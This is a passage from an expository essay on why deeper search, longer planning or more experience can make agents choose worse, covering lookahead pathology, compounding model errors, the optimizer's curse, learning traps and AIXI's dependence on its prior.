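The possible moves and replies in a chess game form a branching diagram called a game tree. A chess program can't follow every branch to the end of the game, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and works backwards from those scores to choose a move. The standard method is minimax search. The program takes the highest score among the possible moves on its own turns, because it will choose the best move, and the lowest on the opponent's turns, because the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.

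Deeper search usually makes a chess program stronger. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) says a key reason for Deep Blue's success was faster hardware, which made deeper searches possible. But around 1980, two researchers independently found that deeper search can also make play worse, an effect researchers call lookahead pathology. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal analysed a simple mathematical model of minimax and was surprised to find that scores passed up the tree were slightly less trustworthy than the scores the program started with. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes the choice of move "more and more random".

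### How errors grow on the way up

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the program, and the program misjudges one position in ten, at random. Each player always has two moves, and when a player can win, only one of the two keeps the win. The program must choose between move A, which wins whatever the opponent does, and move B, which loses if the opponent finds the right reply.

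If the program simply scores the positions after A and B, each score is right 90% of the time. When the two scores are equal, it tosses a coin. Let *a* be the chance that it rates A as a win and *b* the chance that it rates B as a win. It then chooses A with probability

½(1 + *a* − *b*) = ½(1 + 0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose the program looks one move further, at the opponent's replies. Both replies to A leave the program winning, but minimax rates A as a win only if the program scores both correctly, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of misjudging A therefore rises from 10% to 19%. To misjudge B, the program has to score the opponent's winning reply wrongly and the other reply correctly, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The program now chooses A with probability ½(1 + 0.81 − 0.09) = 0.86, so looking further has made it slightly worse.

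Repeating the calculation for deeper searches gives these results:

| Moves searched beyond A and B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 10 | 53% |

At a depth of ten, the program scores 2,048 positions instead of two and does barely better than chance. Minimax treats every score as correct. Each player takes the score that suits it best, so a single wrong score can make a lost position look won. The calculation assumes that the search stops before the end of the game, where the winner would be known.

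### Why chess mostly escapes

In the example, the program's mistakes are independent. In chess, one move usually changes a position only a little, so a program that judges one reply correctly will probably judge another correctly too. If it always got both replies to A right or both wrong, it would misjudge A 10% of the time instead of 19%.

Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, gives an explanation that doesn't depend on this similarity. Chess programs use a wide range of scores instead of just "won" and "lost". A few moves after an even position, the game is still nearly even, but after many moves one side may be clearly ahead. If the scores are off by about the same amount everywhere, the program is less likely to mistake a clear win for a loss than to misjudge who is ahead in a nearly even position. Mistakes about who is winning therefore become rarer further down the tree,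 and in Luštrek's model this is enough to offset their growth as scores are passed back up.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) tested these explanations with simulated games and then with real ones. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology is worst when players have many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the program uses only a few different scores. Nau and colleagues found pathology in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the African board game kalah, and in the 8-puzzle, in which one person slides numbered tiles into order. They concluded that it is more common than researchers had thought, although Nguyen and Ramanujan say it isn't widespread in real games.

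Deeper search can thus improve a program's play in a game overall but worsen it in particular positions. Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games where deeper search helps overall probably have parts of the tree where it leads to worse moves, and they propose a search method that accounts for errors in evaluating positions.

As in the small example, a player in chess often has few good moves. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was winning. Having only one good move is therefore not enough to cause pathology if the program's scores are fine-grained and its errors are related.

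Many newer programs, including AlphaGo, use Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the results of many simulated continuations. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this method can also get worse with more search, even if it scores every position perfectly. This happens when it searches good and bad moves equally, because the averages then include many moves no sensible player would make. Their proof needs an extreme setting. For a search of 1,000 positions, the number that controls how much the program explores would have to be in the thousands. But they also found the problem in experiments on a range of artificial games.

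### How far ahead to plan with a learned model

A chess program knows the rules exactly and makes mistakes only in scoring positions. Most agents also have to learn what their actions lead to. Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis studied how far ahead an agent should plan when it has estimated its model from limited data (*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, 2015).

They let the agent discount future rewards, so that each step counts for a fraction *γ* of the step before. This gives it an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − *γ*) steps. Let *T* be the horizon over which the outcome really matters and *H* the shorter horizon that the agent plans with. Rewards lie between 0 and *R* per step, and the agent has seen the result of each action in each situation *n* times. Written in terms of horizons, their bound says that with high probability the agent loses at most

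*R*(*T* − *H*) + 2*RH*² √(*L* / 2*n*)

compared with the best possible plan. *L* is a logarithm that grows slowly with the number of situations, actions and plans that might turn out best.

The first part of the bound is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which falls as the horizon gets longer. The second part is the loss from fitting the plan to the model's errors, which rises with the square of the horizon and falls as the agent collects more data. An agent with a horizon of one step considers only the next reward, so it can't be hurt by errors in its predictions of where its actions lead. With a longer horizon, more plans could look best, and which one does depends partly on accidents in the data, just as a very flexible curve fitted to a few points partly follows their noise.

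If *L* stays fixed, the bound is smallest at *H* = ¼√(2*n*/*L*). With *L* = 10, the best horizon is 5 steps after 2,000 observations of each action and 50 steps after 200,000. An agent needs a hundred times as much data to plan ten times as far ahead. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so the best horizon in a particular problem may be longer. But in simulations with small, randomly generated problems, Jiang and colleagues found that the best horizon grew with the amount of data.

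### Errors that build on each other

Learned models usually predict one step at a time, and each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so small errors compound. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, it gets six steps in a row right 74% of the time, but twenty in a row only 36% of the time.

*HaM-World* (2026) describes a program that learns to control simulated bodies and plans six steps ahead. On a task in which a mechanical finger spins an object, its prediction error was 16 times as large after twenty steps as after three. To see what this did to its performance, the researchers kept the trained model as it was and changed only the planning horizon:

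| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 | +5% |
| Running | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 | −9% |
| Reaching a target | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 | −16% |
| Spinning an object | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 | −86% |

Planning twenty steps ahead gave lower returns than planning six on three of the four tasks, and each decision took three to five times as long. But the shortest plan wasn't always best, since planning 12 or 14 steps ahead worked better than six on two tasks.

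Prediction errors may not explain the whole decline. The program tested the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, but a twenty-step plan contains many more choices than a six-step one, so the search may have missed good long plans. The researchers also didn't retrain the model for longer horizons. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the decline came from the model's errors and how much came from testing too few plans.

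### When better predictions made worse plans

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), by the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh, reports an apparent exception to the expectation that a more accurate model allows longer plans. Singh was reproducing LeWorldModel, a program that learns to predict what it will see next. In the test, a dot has to move through two rooms joined by a door until it reaches the position shown in a goal picture. Singh compared three trained versions of the model on goals taken from 25 and 100 frames later in a recording. The table gives the one-step prediction error as a share of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

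| Model | Prediction error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached, 50 steps allowed | Far goals reached, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| The developers' version | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random moves | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate models did better on near goals, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin on far goals. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models ended up further from the goal on average than random moves did.

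The evidence is thin, since there were only three models, each trained once, and 50 attempts at each test. The least accurate model also used one previous frame while the others used three, which could explain the result. Singh suggested that accurate models might lead the planner to commit to extreme moves, but didn't test the idea.

A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), found a different cause in how the planner scored predicted futures. The corrected model could predict far enough ahead. Even at 75 steps, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved, and the planner never looked beyond 25 steps. The planner gave better scores to futures that were closer to the goal in the model's internal representation, but this measured distance stopped rising at a true distance of about 80 units, in an arena roughly 192 units across. Beyond about 120 units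 it fell slightly, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal.

Singh replaced only the scoring rule. The corrected model's success on far goals rose from 26% to 88% with a rule based on straight-line distance, and to 98% with one that estimated the number of steps between two pictures. The second rule did better because it had learned to account for the wall, rating positions on the other side as 24% further away than positions on the same side at the same straight-line distance.

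The developers' version improved too, from 14% to 70% with straight-line distance, but only to 34% with the learned rule. Singh attributes the smaller gain to the model's less accurate predictions, because the learned rule was bad at scoring pictures that differed from real ones. Accurate predictions seem to help after all when the scoring rule is sound. However, Singh didn't try the new rules on the least accurate model, and these results come from one simple environment.

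The case shows a gap in the argument that an intelligent agent predicts what each action leads to and chooses accordingly. To choose well, the agent must also recognize which predicted future is better, and improving its predictions alone won't help if it gets that wrong.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Some prediction errors do no harm because they concern things irrelevant to the decision. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The other six describe distractions, such as a light that switches on and off.

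Wang and colleagues took a perfect model and added random errors either to the numbers that matter or to the distractions. Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with errors in the distractions reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as the perfect model, while the other reached it 37% of the time. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with errors in the numbers that matter.

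Errors in the relevant numbers did more damage the further ahead the agent planned, while errors in the distractions had no effect at any planning depth. Which errors mattered depended on the task. When a colour that had been a distraction began to show which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model that misjudged it fell from 97% to 82%.

Average error can also hide a rare mistake that ruins every plan. One model learned from 12,000 random moves, which hardly ever included picking up the key. It was fairly accurate on average but never learned that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. The door stayed shut in every plan it simulated, so the agent never set out for the goal and succeeded 0% of the time. The theorem by Richens and colleagues allows large relative errors about rare events, and in this case such an error made planning fail.

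These results come mostly from models with artificial errors. Among the seven models that learned from data, neither total error nor error in the relevant numbers reliably predicted success, and the model with the lowest relevant error reached the goal only 4% of the time. An agent therefore can't use a single accuracy figure to judge how far it can trust its plans.

### The optimizer's curse

Even an agent whose estimates are right on average will tend to be disappointed by the options it chooses, because the option that looks best is more likely than the others to be one whose value it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

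Suppose an agent compares ten options that are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option will appear to be worth about 1.5. If every option is equally worthless, this does no harm beyond the disappointment. But suppose there is also a safe option that the agent knows to be worth exactly 1:

| Uncertain options considered | Average apparent value of the best one | Chance that it looks better than the safe option |
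|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | nearly 100% |

An agent that takes these estimates at face value does worse the more options it considers. It usually chooses the safe option when there is one uncertain alternative, but almost never when there are a hundred.

Considering more options can still help. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of ten options appears to be worth about 2.2 and is really worth about 1.1. The best-looking of a hundred appears to be worth about 3.5 and is really worth about 1.8, so the agent is more disappointed with a hundred options but still better off. The curse leads to bad choices mainly when some estimates are much less reliable than others and the agent treats them all as equally reliable.

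Long-range planning creates these conditions. Estimates for distant outcomes are less reliable, and there are far more long plans than short ones. Many long plans overlap, so the errors in their estimates aren't independent, but the search still has many chances to find a plan that looks good because of an error.

The blog post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes a more severe version of the problem, in which people search through possible future worlds for the one that best meets their criteria. Since the criteria only roughly match what people value, the top-scoring world is likely to be one that excels at seeming good. Unlike in the optimizer's curse, where random errors favour an option, the option here scores highly by exploiting a systematic fault in the criteria. Singh's planner had a fault of this kind, since it could gain by moving away from the goal.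 The post suggests choosing at random among the worlds that are good enough, or searching fewer worlds, though it notes that a small search may not find a good one.

### Three remedies

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is to shrink each estimate towards what the agent would have expected beforehand, and to shrink unreliable estimates more. If true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of *τ*, and the error in an estimate has a standard deviation of *σ*, the agent should multiply the estimate by

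*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

If *τ* = 1, a short plan that appears to be worth 2, with an error of size 1, is worth 1 on average. A long plan that appears to be worth 5, with an error of size 3, is worth only 0.5 on average. The agent should choose the short plan, although the long one looked more than twice as good. But it can make this correction only if it knows roughly how large its errors are and how much the true values vary.

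Another remedy is to plan less far ahead. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) simulated batteries that make money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. The most profitable planning horizon was shorter when price forecasts were less certain. With perfect forecasts, a longer horizon never lowers profit, though beyond some point it stops helping. A battery that charges and discharges quickly gains little from distant forecasts. Slower storage, such as hydrogen, requires planning further ahead, so bad forecasts hurt its results more.

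The third remedy is replanning. The agent makes a plan, carries out only the first step, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control and have used it in industry since the 1970s. Errors still build up within each plan, but they don't carry over to the next one, because each new plan starts from what actually happened. The prey in Mugan and MacIver's simulation also replanned after each move, though with an accurate model.

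Planning further ahead can make an agent replan less often. Luštrek tested a pathfinding program on maps from commercial computer games and found that deeper search often gave slightly worse paths. One reason was that the program searched again only after taking as many steps as it had looked ahead, so with a shallower search it corrected its path more often.

But replanning doesn't make a long horizon safe. The program in *HaM-World* replanned at every step and still lost 86% of its return on the spinning task when it looked twenty steps ahead. Each step it took came from a long plan, and a new observation can't improve a step already taken. Replanning helps least when that step is hard to undo, as when a farmer has already planted cotton because of a bad forecast.

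### Would an intelligent agent adopt them unprompted?

In principle, a sufficiently careful reasoner could find these remedies itself. In the small game tree, the program could keep the scores it gave to A and B before searching deeper. Given how often each kind of score is wrong, it could combine these with the deeper scores, and its expected result would never be worse than with the first two alone. Good's theorem applies because looking further provides information that is free apart from the time it takes. Minimax goes wrong because it treats uncertain scores as certain, like the bettor who trusted the weather report completely.

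But an agent that searches and predicts well may still weigh its own errors incorrectly. Researchers had been studying computer chess for about 30 years before Beal and Nau described lookahead pathology. Many studies of battery scheduling use a 24-hour horizon without justifying it in detail, according to de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues, although the choice may not matter much for fast batteries. In *HaM-World*, people set the program's horizon at six steps and learned from tests when a longer one would help.

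Trial and error is probably the most realistic way for an agent to find the right horizon. If it faces the same kind of task many times, it can compare the results of short and long plans without understanding why one does better. de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues cite a program by Bøhn and colleagues that learns by trial and error how far ahead to plan in each situation. The program does better this way than with a fixed horizon. Its designers set it up to learn this, but a more intelligent agent could plausibly decide to do so on its own.

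But the agent has to measure the right thing. If it had judged Singh's three models by their one-step predictions, it would have rejected the one that reached more far goals than the others under the original scoring rule. It also needs to see how its plans turn out. An agent that plans a few seconds ahead gets thousands of results a day, while one that plans thirty years ahead may get only one, too late to use. The second agent can still infer from its shorter plans that its longer ones are probably worse than they look, but it has to guess by how much.

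## Learners misled by their own experience

Trial and error works only if past results are a fair guide to future ones. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) describes a chicken that is misled by past results. A man feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature".

The chicken may have reasoned correctly. Suppose it starts with no idea how often the man brings food and treats every frequency as equally likely. After *n* days of food in a row, it should expect food the next day with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), according to a standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. This probability rises with each feeding, so the chicken is most confident on the morning it dies. After 100 days of food, the probability is about 99%.

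A more intelligent chicken might notice that its meals fit two explanations equally well. The man would feed it for 100 days whether he was keeping it as a pet or fattening it for the table. Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change their relative probabilities, so a chicken that gave the fattening hypothesis a 50% chance at the start should still give it 50% after 100 meals. This chicken at least knows that it can't infer the man's plans from its meals. To learn more, it needs another kind of evidence, such as what happened to older chickens. Even if it learned that the man planned to kill it, it would still need a way to escape.

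The man brings the food whatever the chicken does. In many other cases, what a learner sees depends on what it chooses, so its mistakes can keep it from seeing evidence that would correct them.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. Denrell and March named the hot stove effect after this cat in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They suggest that people and organizations often seem to dislike risk and change because ordinary learning repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't. The usual explanation is that this dislike is part of their character.

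Suppose a risky option pays +5 or −3 with equal chance, and a safe one always pays 0. The risky option is better because it pays +1 a round on average. A learner tries it once, keeps it after a win and drops it for good after a loss. Half of such learners give up the better option, and they never discover their mistake because choosing the safe option gives them no new information about the risky one.

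Paying closer attention to the results can make this worse. Another learner keeps a running average and drops the risky option as soon as the average falls below zero. This learner may start with a win and still give up after two later losses, and about 72% of learners who follow this rule eventually drop the option. Learners do better if they try the option more times before judging it. The chance of seeing a negative average is 17% after ten tries and 0.6% after a hundred. Each extra try gains 1 on average, but the learner doesn't know that yet.

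A learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and soon sees that it is worse than it seemed. Experience can therefore correct the optimizer's curse, which makes agents overrate the options they choose, but it can't correct a low opinion of an option that nobody tries any more.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that the bias remains even when learners only choose an option less often after bad results, rather than avoiding it completely. Even among learners who update by Bayes' rule, most end up underestimating the option. Their estimates are still right on average over all the cases their prior allows, because the minority who overestimate the option do so by a larger amount.

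### Friendly bees and dangerous bees

In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis describe a related trap in which chance plays no part. They asked 101 people to play a beekeeper who visits one hive after another. A cartoon showed what kind of bee lived in each hive. The bees differed in four features (legs, wings, antennae, and stripes or spots), which made 16 varieties. Two of the features determined whether a bee was dangerous. For example, the four varieties with both spots and antennae might be dangerous and the other 12 friendly. Harvesting honey from friendly bees earned 2 cents, harvesting from dangerous bees cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

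Each person made 64 choices. Some learned what kind of hive it was after every choice, while others found out only if they tried to harvest. In a test afterwards, the first group chose correctly 81.5% of the time and the second 71.5%. People in the second group tended to follow a rule based on one feature, such as "avoid all spotted bees".

Of every 16 bees, a learner who follows that rule avoids the four dangerous ones along with four friendly ones, and earns 16 cents instead of the 24 that the best rule would bring. The learner is never stung, so the rule seems to work perfectly. Someone who has stopped noticing antennae also has a good reason to keep following it, because half of all spotted bees are dangerous and approaching one at random loses 4 cents on average.

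Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a program that learns which features to attend to. Selective attention helped the program when it got feedback on every hive, but trapped it when it got feedback only on the hives it approached. The trap disappeared when the researchers gave the program the same amount of feedback on hives picked at random, so the cause was the program's own choice of hives rather than a shortage of data. Selective attention normally speeds up learning, but here it led the program to stop collecting the evidence it needed.

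*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) describes later experiments in which people still fell into the trap despite several changes meant to prevent it. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 20% found the best rule and about 45% settled on a single feature. FORRT's online replication record, also titled *The limits of learning*, lists two successful replications of the study. The effect in one was somewhat smaller than in the original (0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.60).

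Early luck affects who learns the wrong rule. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) gave 456 people a version of the task with three features and controlled the order of the first 24 bees. In the misleading order, people met a dangerous bee before they had seen every kind of safe bee, so a single feature seemed to explain the danger. In the helpful order, they saw all the safe kinds first. The table shows which rule people followed after all 96 choices.

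| Feedback | Order of the first bees | Best rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every choice | Random | 72% | 5% |
| After every choice | Misleading | 72% | 8% |
| After every choice | Helpful | 84% | 4% |
| Only after approaching | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Only after approaching | Misleading | 40% | 43% |
| Only after approaching | Helpful | 54% | 29% |

When people got feedback on every bee, the order hardly mattered, because they corrected a bad start as they saw later bees. When they got feedback only on the bees they approached, the misleading order doubled the share of people in the trap. The helpful order didn't clearly protect anyone, since the difference between 21% and 29% amounts to six people. People who followed a one-feature rule earned about a third less than those who found the best rule, but more than those who followed no clear rule. Trapped learners have usually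 learned something true and useful, which is partly why they stop looking for a better rule.

### Blaming the team

A learner with plenty of data can also go wrong if its model is misspecified. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study people who are certain that they are more able than they are. In one of their examples, an overconfident team member is disappointed with the team's results, concludes that the others must be weak or lazy, and takes more control. This makes the results worse, which seems to confirm that the others are weak or lazy.

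In one version of the model, the average result is

*a* + *φ* − *L*(*e* − *φ*).

In the case of a manager, *a* is the manager's ability, *φ* is the team's ability and *e* is how much freedom the manager gives the team. *L* is the loss from giving the team more or less freedom than suits it. As a simplified example, suppose both abilities are actually 0 and the loss is 0.8 per unit of mismatch. The manager is certain that their own ability is 1, but starts with a correct estimate of the team's ability. Each period lasts long enough for good and bad luck to average out.

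| Period | Manager's view of the team | Result the manager expects | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| 3 | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| 4 | −1.49 | −0.49 | −1.19 |
| In the long run | −5 | −4 | −4 |

In the first period, the manager gives the team the right amount of freedom, expects a result of 1 and gets 0. A team ability of −0.56 would explain this. The manager's and team's abilities would then add up to 0.44, and giving such a weak team too much freedom would have lowered the result by 0.44, to 0. The manager therefore gives the team less freedom in the second period. Because the team is better than the manager thinks, this lowers the result to −0.44, which the manager can explain only by concluding that the team is even weaker.

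The decline stops when the manager believes the team's ability is −5, because the manager then expects a result of −4 and gets it. More data can't correct the belief, since every new result matches the forecast. Heidhues and colleagues show that even if the manager looked back over infinitely many results and inferred how much luck each must have involved, they would find exactly the pattern of luck they expected. The manager updates faultlessly throughout, so better inference from the same starting point would lead to the same false belief.

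The manager's error grows when decisions matter more. If each unit of mismatch lowers the result by 0.5 instead of 0.8, the manager ends up rating the team's ability at −2 and getting a result of −1. If it lowers the result by 0.9, the rating is −10 and the result is −9. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the error always grows in this way when the best action depends on the two abilities in opposite ways, or depends only on the team's. A more harmful mistake produces worse results, and the manager has to think even less of the team to explain them.

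Planning ahead to gain information may not help either. Heidhues and colleagues prove for a special case that people who consider what they might learn from each action end up with the same false belief. Once they feel sure about the team, they stop experimenting because they think they have nothing left to learn.

Underconfidence does much less damage. A manager who is certain that their ability is −1 gets better results than expected, decides that the team is good and gives it too much freedom. The excess freedom makes the results worse, which lowers the manager's opinion of the team. In the example, the manager settles on an estimate of 0.56 for the team's ability and loses only 0.44. Overconfidence can be harmless if results depend only on the manager's effort and the total ability of the team, manager included. A manager who overrates themselves will then underrate the others by just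 enough to get the total right, and will choose the right effort.

In their model, Heidhues and colleagues assume that people never revise their opinion of themselves. They cite psychologists who find that people are very reluctant to lower that opinion, and they show that the same false belief arises if people do learn about their ability but overrate their own contribution. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that overconfident participants in the laboratory formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and that letting them experiment and gather new information sometimes made this worse.

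### A prior that forbids experiments

Even an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate doesn't get the highest reward in all of them. Hutter proposed such an agent, called AIXI, in 2000. It gives simpler environments a higher prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could run it, because it needs unlimited computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

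AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on that prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to build a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). They take an ordinary prior and add an environment that behaves normally until the agent first departs from the policy, then permanently stops all rewards.

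Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and AIXI gives this punishing environment a probability of 80%. Departing from the policy can then earn at most 0.2 per step on average, since there is only a 20% chance that it goes unpunished. AIXI follows the policy if it expects to earn more than that by doing so. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A policy that gets only every third digit right earns 1/3 per step on average. The dogmatic AIXI keeps following it and never tries tossing a coin, which would earn 1/2.

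While AIXI obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary ones predict exactly the same observations, so the 80% never changes. The chicken's meals were uninformative for the same reason. For any threshold *ε*, a prior that gives the punishing environment a probability of 1/(1 + *ε*) keeps AIXI obedient as long as it expects the policy to earn more than *ε*. Like the manager, AIXI will still learn to predict the results of its own policy accurately, but it will remain wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

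This is a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence too. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as any agent can on a measure that uses an ordinary prior. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets nearly the top score for some choice of the measure's prior. Whether one agent is more intelligent than another on this measure therefore depends partly on which environments one thinks are likely.

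Leike and Hutter agree that their prior is unnatural, but an agent has to start with some prior, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. People also hold beliefs of roughly this form. Someone who grew up believing that leaving their religion brings eternal punishment has no safe way to test that belief, and years of obedience provide no evidence either way. The same kind of belief keeps people from touching the live rail on an electric railway, and in that case it is true. They haven't tested it themselves, but they know about the danger from what happened to others and from a general understanding of electricity.

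### Would a more intelligent learner escape?

A natural objection is that these learners aren't intelligent enough. A more intelligent learner would ask how its data was produced, doubt its own model and experiment. Each of these methods works in some of the cases.

Asking how the data came about helps if the learner can then get better data. A company that rejects applicants without a degree never finds out how they would have done, but it could hire a few of them and compare. A learner can also watch others. Budiono and colleagues gave people who had fallen into the bee trap another 64 choices. None of the 19 who continued alone found the best rule. About a third of another 25 found it when they could see the choices, but not the results, of a partner who followed it. When the partner followed a different one-feature rule, over 90% stayed in the trap. This partner approached the bees they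 were wrongly avoiding, which could have alerted them to their mistake, but they may have found the partner's rule too hard to work out or thought the partner was playing badly.

Doubting the model would let the manager correct the mistake. With both abilities at 0, the model predicts the actual result in every row of the table, but with the manager's ability at 1, no single view of the team fits even the first two rows. A manager who gave the true ability a small probability from the start, and compared all the periods, would soon find it more likely. The same comparison works later. At a view of −5, the manager expects that a little more freedom would lower the result from −4 to −4.8, when it would really raise it to −3.2. The manager has the evidence, or could easily get it, but doesn't doubt the model. Greater intelligence may not change that, since people with high test scores show myside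 bias about as much as anyone else.

Exploring is the obvious answer to the hot stove effect, and a good planner does more of it. Suppose a learner knows that the risky option pays +5 or −3 but treats every chance of winning as equally likely at first. After one loss, it should put the chance of a win at 1/3, which makes another try worth

⅓ × 5 − ⅔ × 3 = −⅓.

A learner who thinks only about the next round therefore stops. But another try has a 1/3 chance of a win, which would raise the estimate to 1/2 and make every later round worth +1, so it is worthwhile if at least two more rounds follow. Good's theorem doesn't settle such cases because it covers only free information, and here the learner must risk a loss to get it. A learner who plans ahead can weigh that risk against the value of the information. Even this learner will stop after enough losses, and by bad luck one learner in 32 will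 lose five rounds in a row.

But more capable learners don't always explore more. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* describes a similar task with a learning trap, in which young children explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the environment better. Adults are better at most mental tasks, but they seem to have settled sooner for what already worked. Exploring can mean giving up known rewards, so settling early can be reasonable when the learner won't have long to use what it finds out.

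Researchers have also tried to correct AIXI by making it explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. An agent that thinks permanent punishment is 80% likely would then ignore the threat about one time in five. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that two agents related to AIXI behave almost optimally in the long run if they act at random a small fraction of the time.

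Leike and Hutter see less value in guarantees of this kind. BayesExp, an earlier agent with extra exploration, has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation. If it falls into a situation with no rewards and no way out, every action there is equally good, so the agent counts as optimal.

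### When a test cannot be undone

A failed test usually does harm once, while a good discovery helps for as long as the agent can use it, so an agent with a long future should test almost anything it can recover from. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per round and finds a new option that would give 1.5 per round if it is safe. If the option is harmful, the agent loses 10 once and returns to what it was doing. With 100 rounds left, the option is worth trying if the chance of harm is below 83%. With 1,000 rounds left, the limit rises to 98%.

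Now suppose the harmful option would end all future rewards. If *p* is the chance of this, the test is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × 1.5 > 1,

which means that *p* must be below 1/3. The number of rounds makes no difference, because a longer future increases what the agent could lose as much as what it could gain.

The agent also can't learn *p* from its own attempts. If it overestimates the chance of disaster, it never tries the option and so never discovers the mistake. If it underestimates the chance, it may not survive to correct the mistake. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes both errors in animals whose surroundings people have changed quickly, and explains why learning may fail to correct either one. An animal that avoids a harmless new food might try it some day, but an animal that eats a deadly one dies before it can learn to avoid it.

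*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under fairly general conditions, an agent that is certain to become optimal in the long run, whatever environment it is in, has to try everything again and again. If something in its environment can destroy it, it will therefore eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. For an agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing many others too.

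If an agent explores by acting at random 1% of the time, and one of its ten possible actions is fatal, it has a 0.1% chance of dying at each step. It has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's approach succeeds without extra exploration in some environments. The agent must observe its situation fully, be able to reach every situation from every other, and look further ahead as time goes on. Under these conditions, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule eventually becomes optimal, even with a bad prior, because it can recover from any mistake and the gains from any test eventually outweigh the losses. Richens and colleagues also assumed that every situation can be reached from every other. The familiar argument about intelligence is strongest under this assumption, which is false for anything that can die.

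When a mistake would be fatal, an intelligent agent has to learn about the danger without making it. It can study what happened to others, as people did with live rails, or work out the danger from general laws it has tested safely elsewhere. It can also start with a small test, such as a low dose of a new drug. These methods save many lives, but they all depend on the untested case resembling the tested ones. If a drug is harmful only above a certain dose, a lower dose reveals little about that harm, and the first person to take a full dose can't learn from anyone else who has taken one.

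## Worlds without learnable laws

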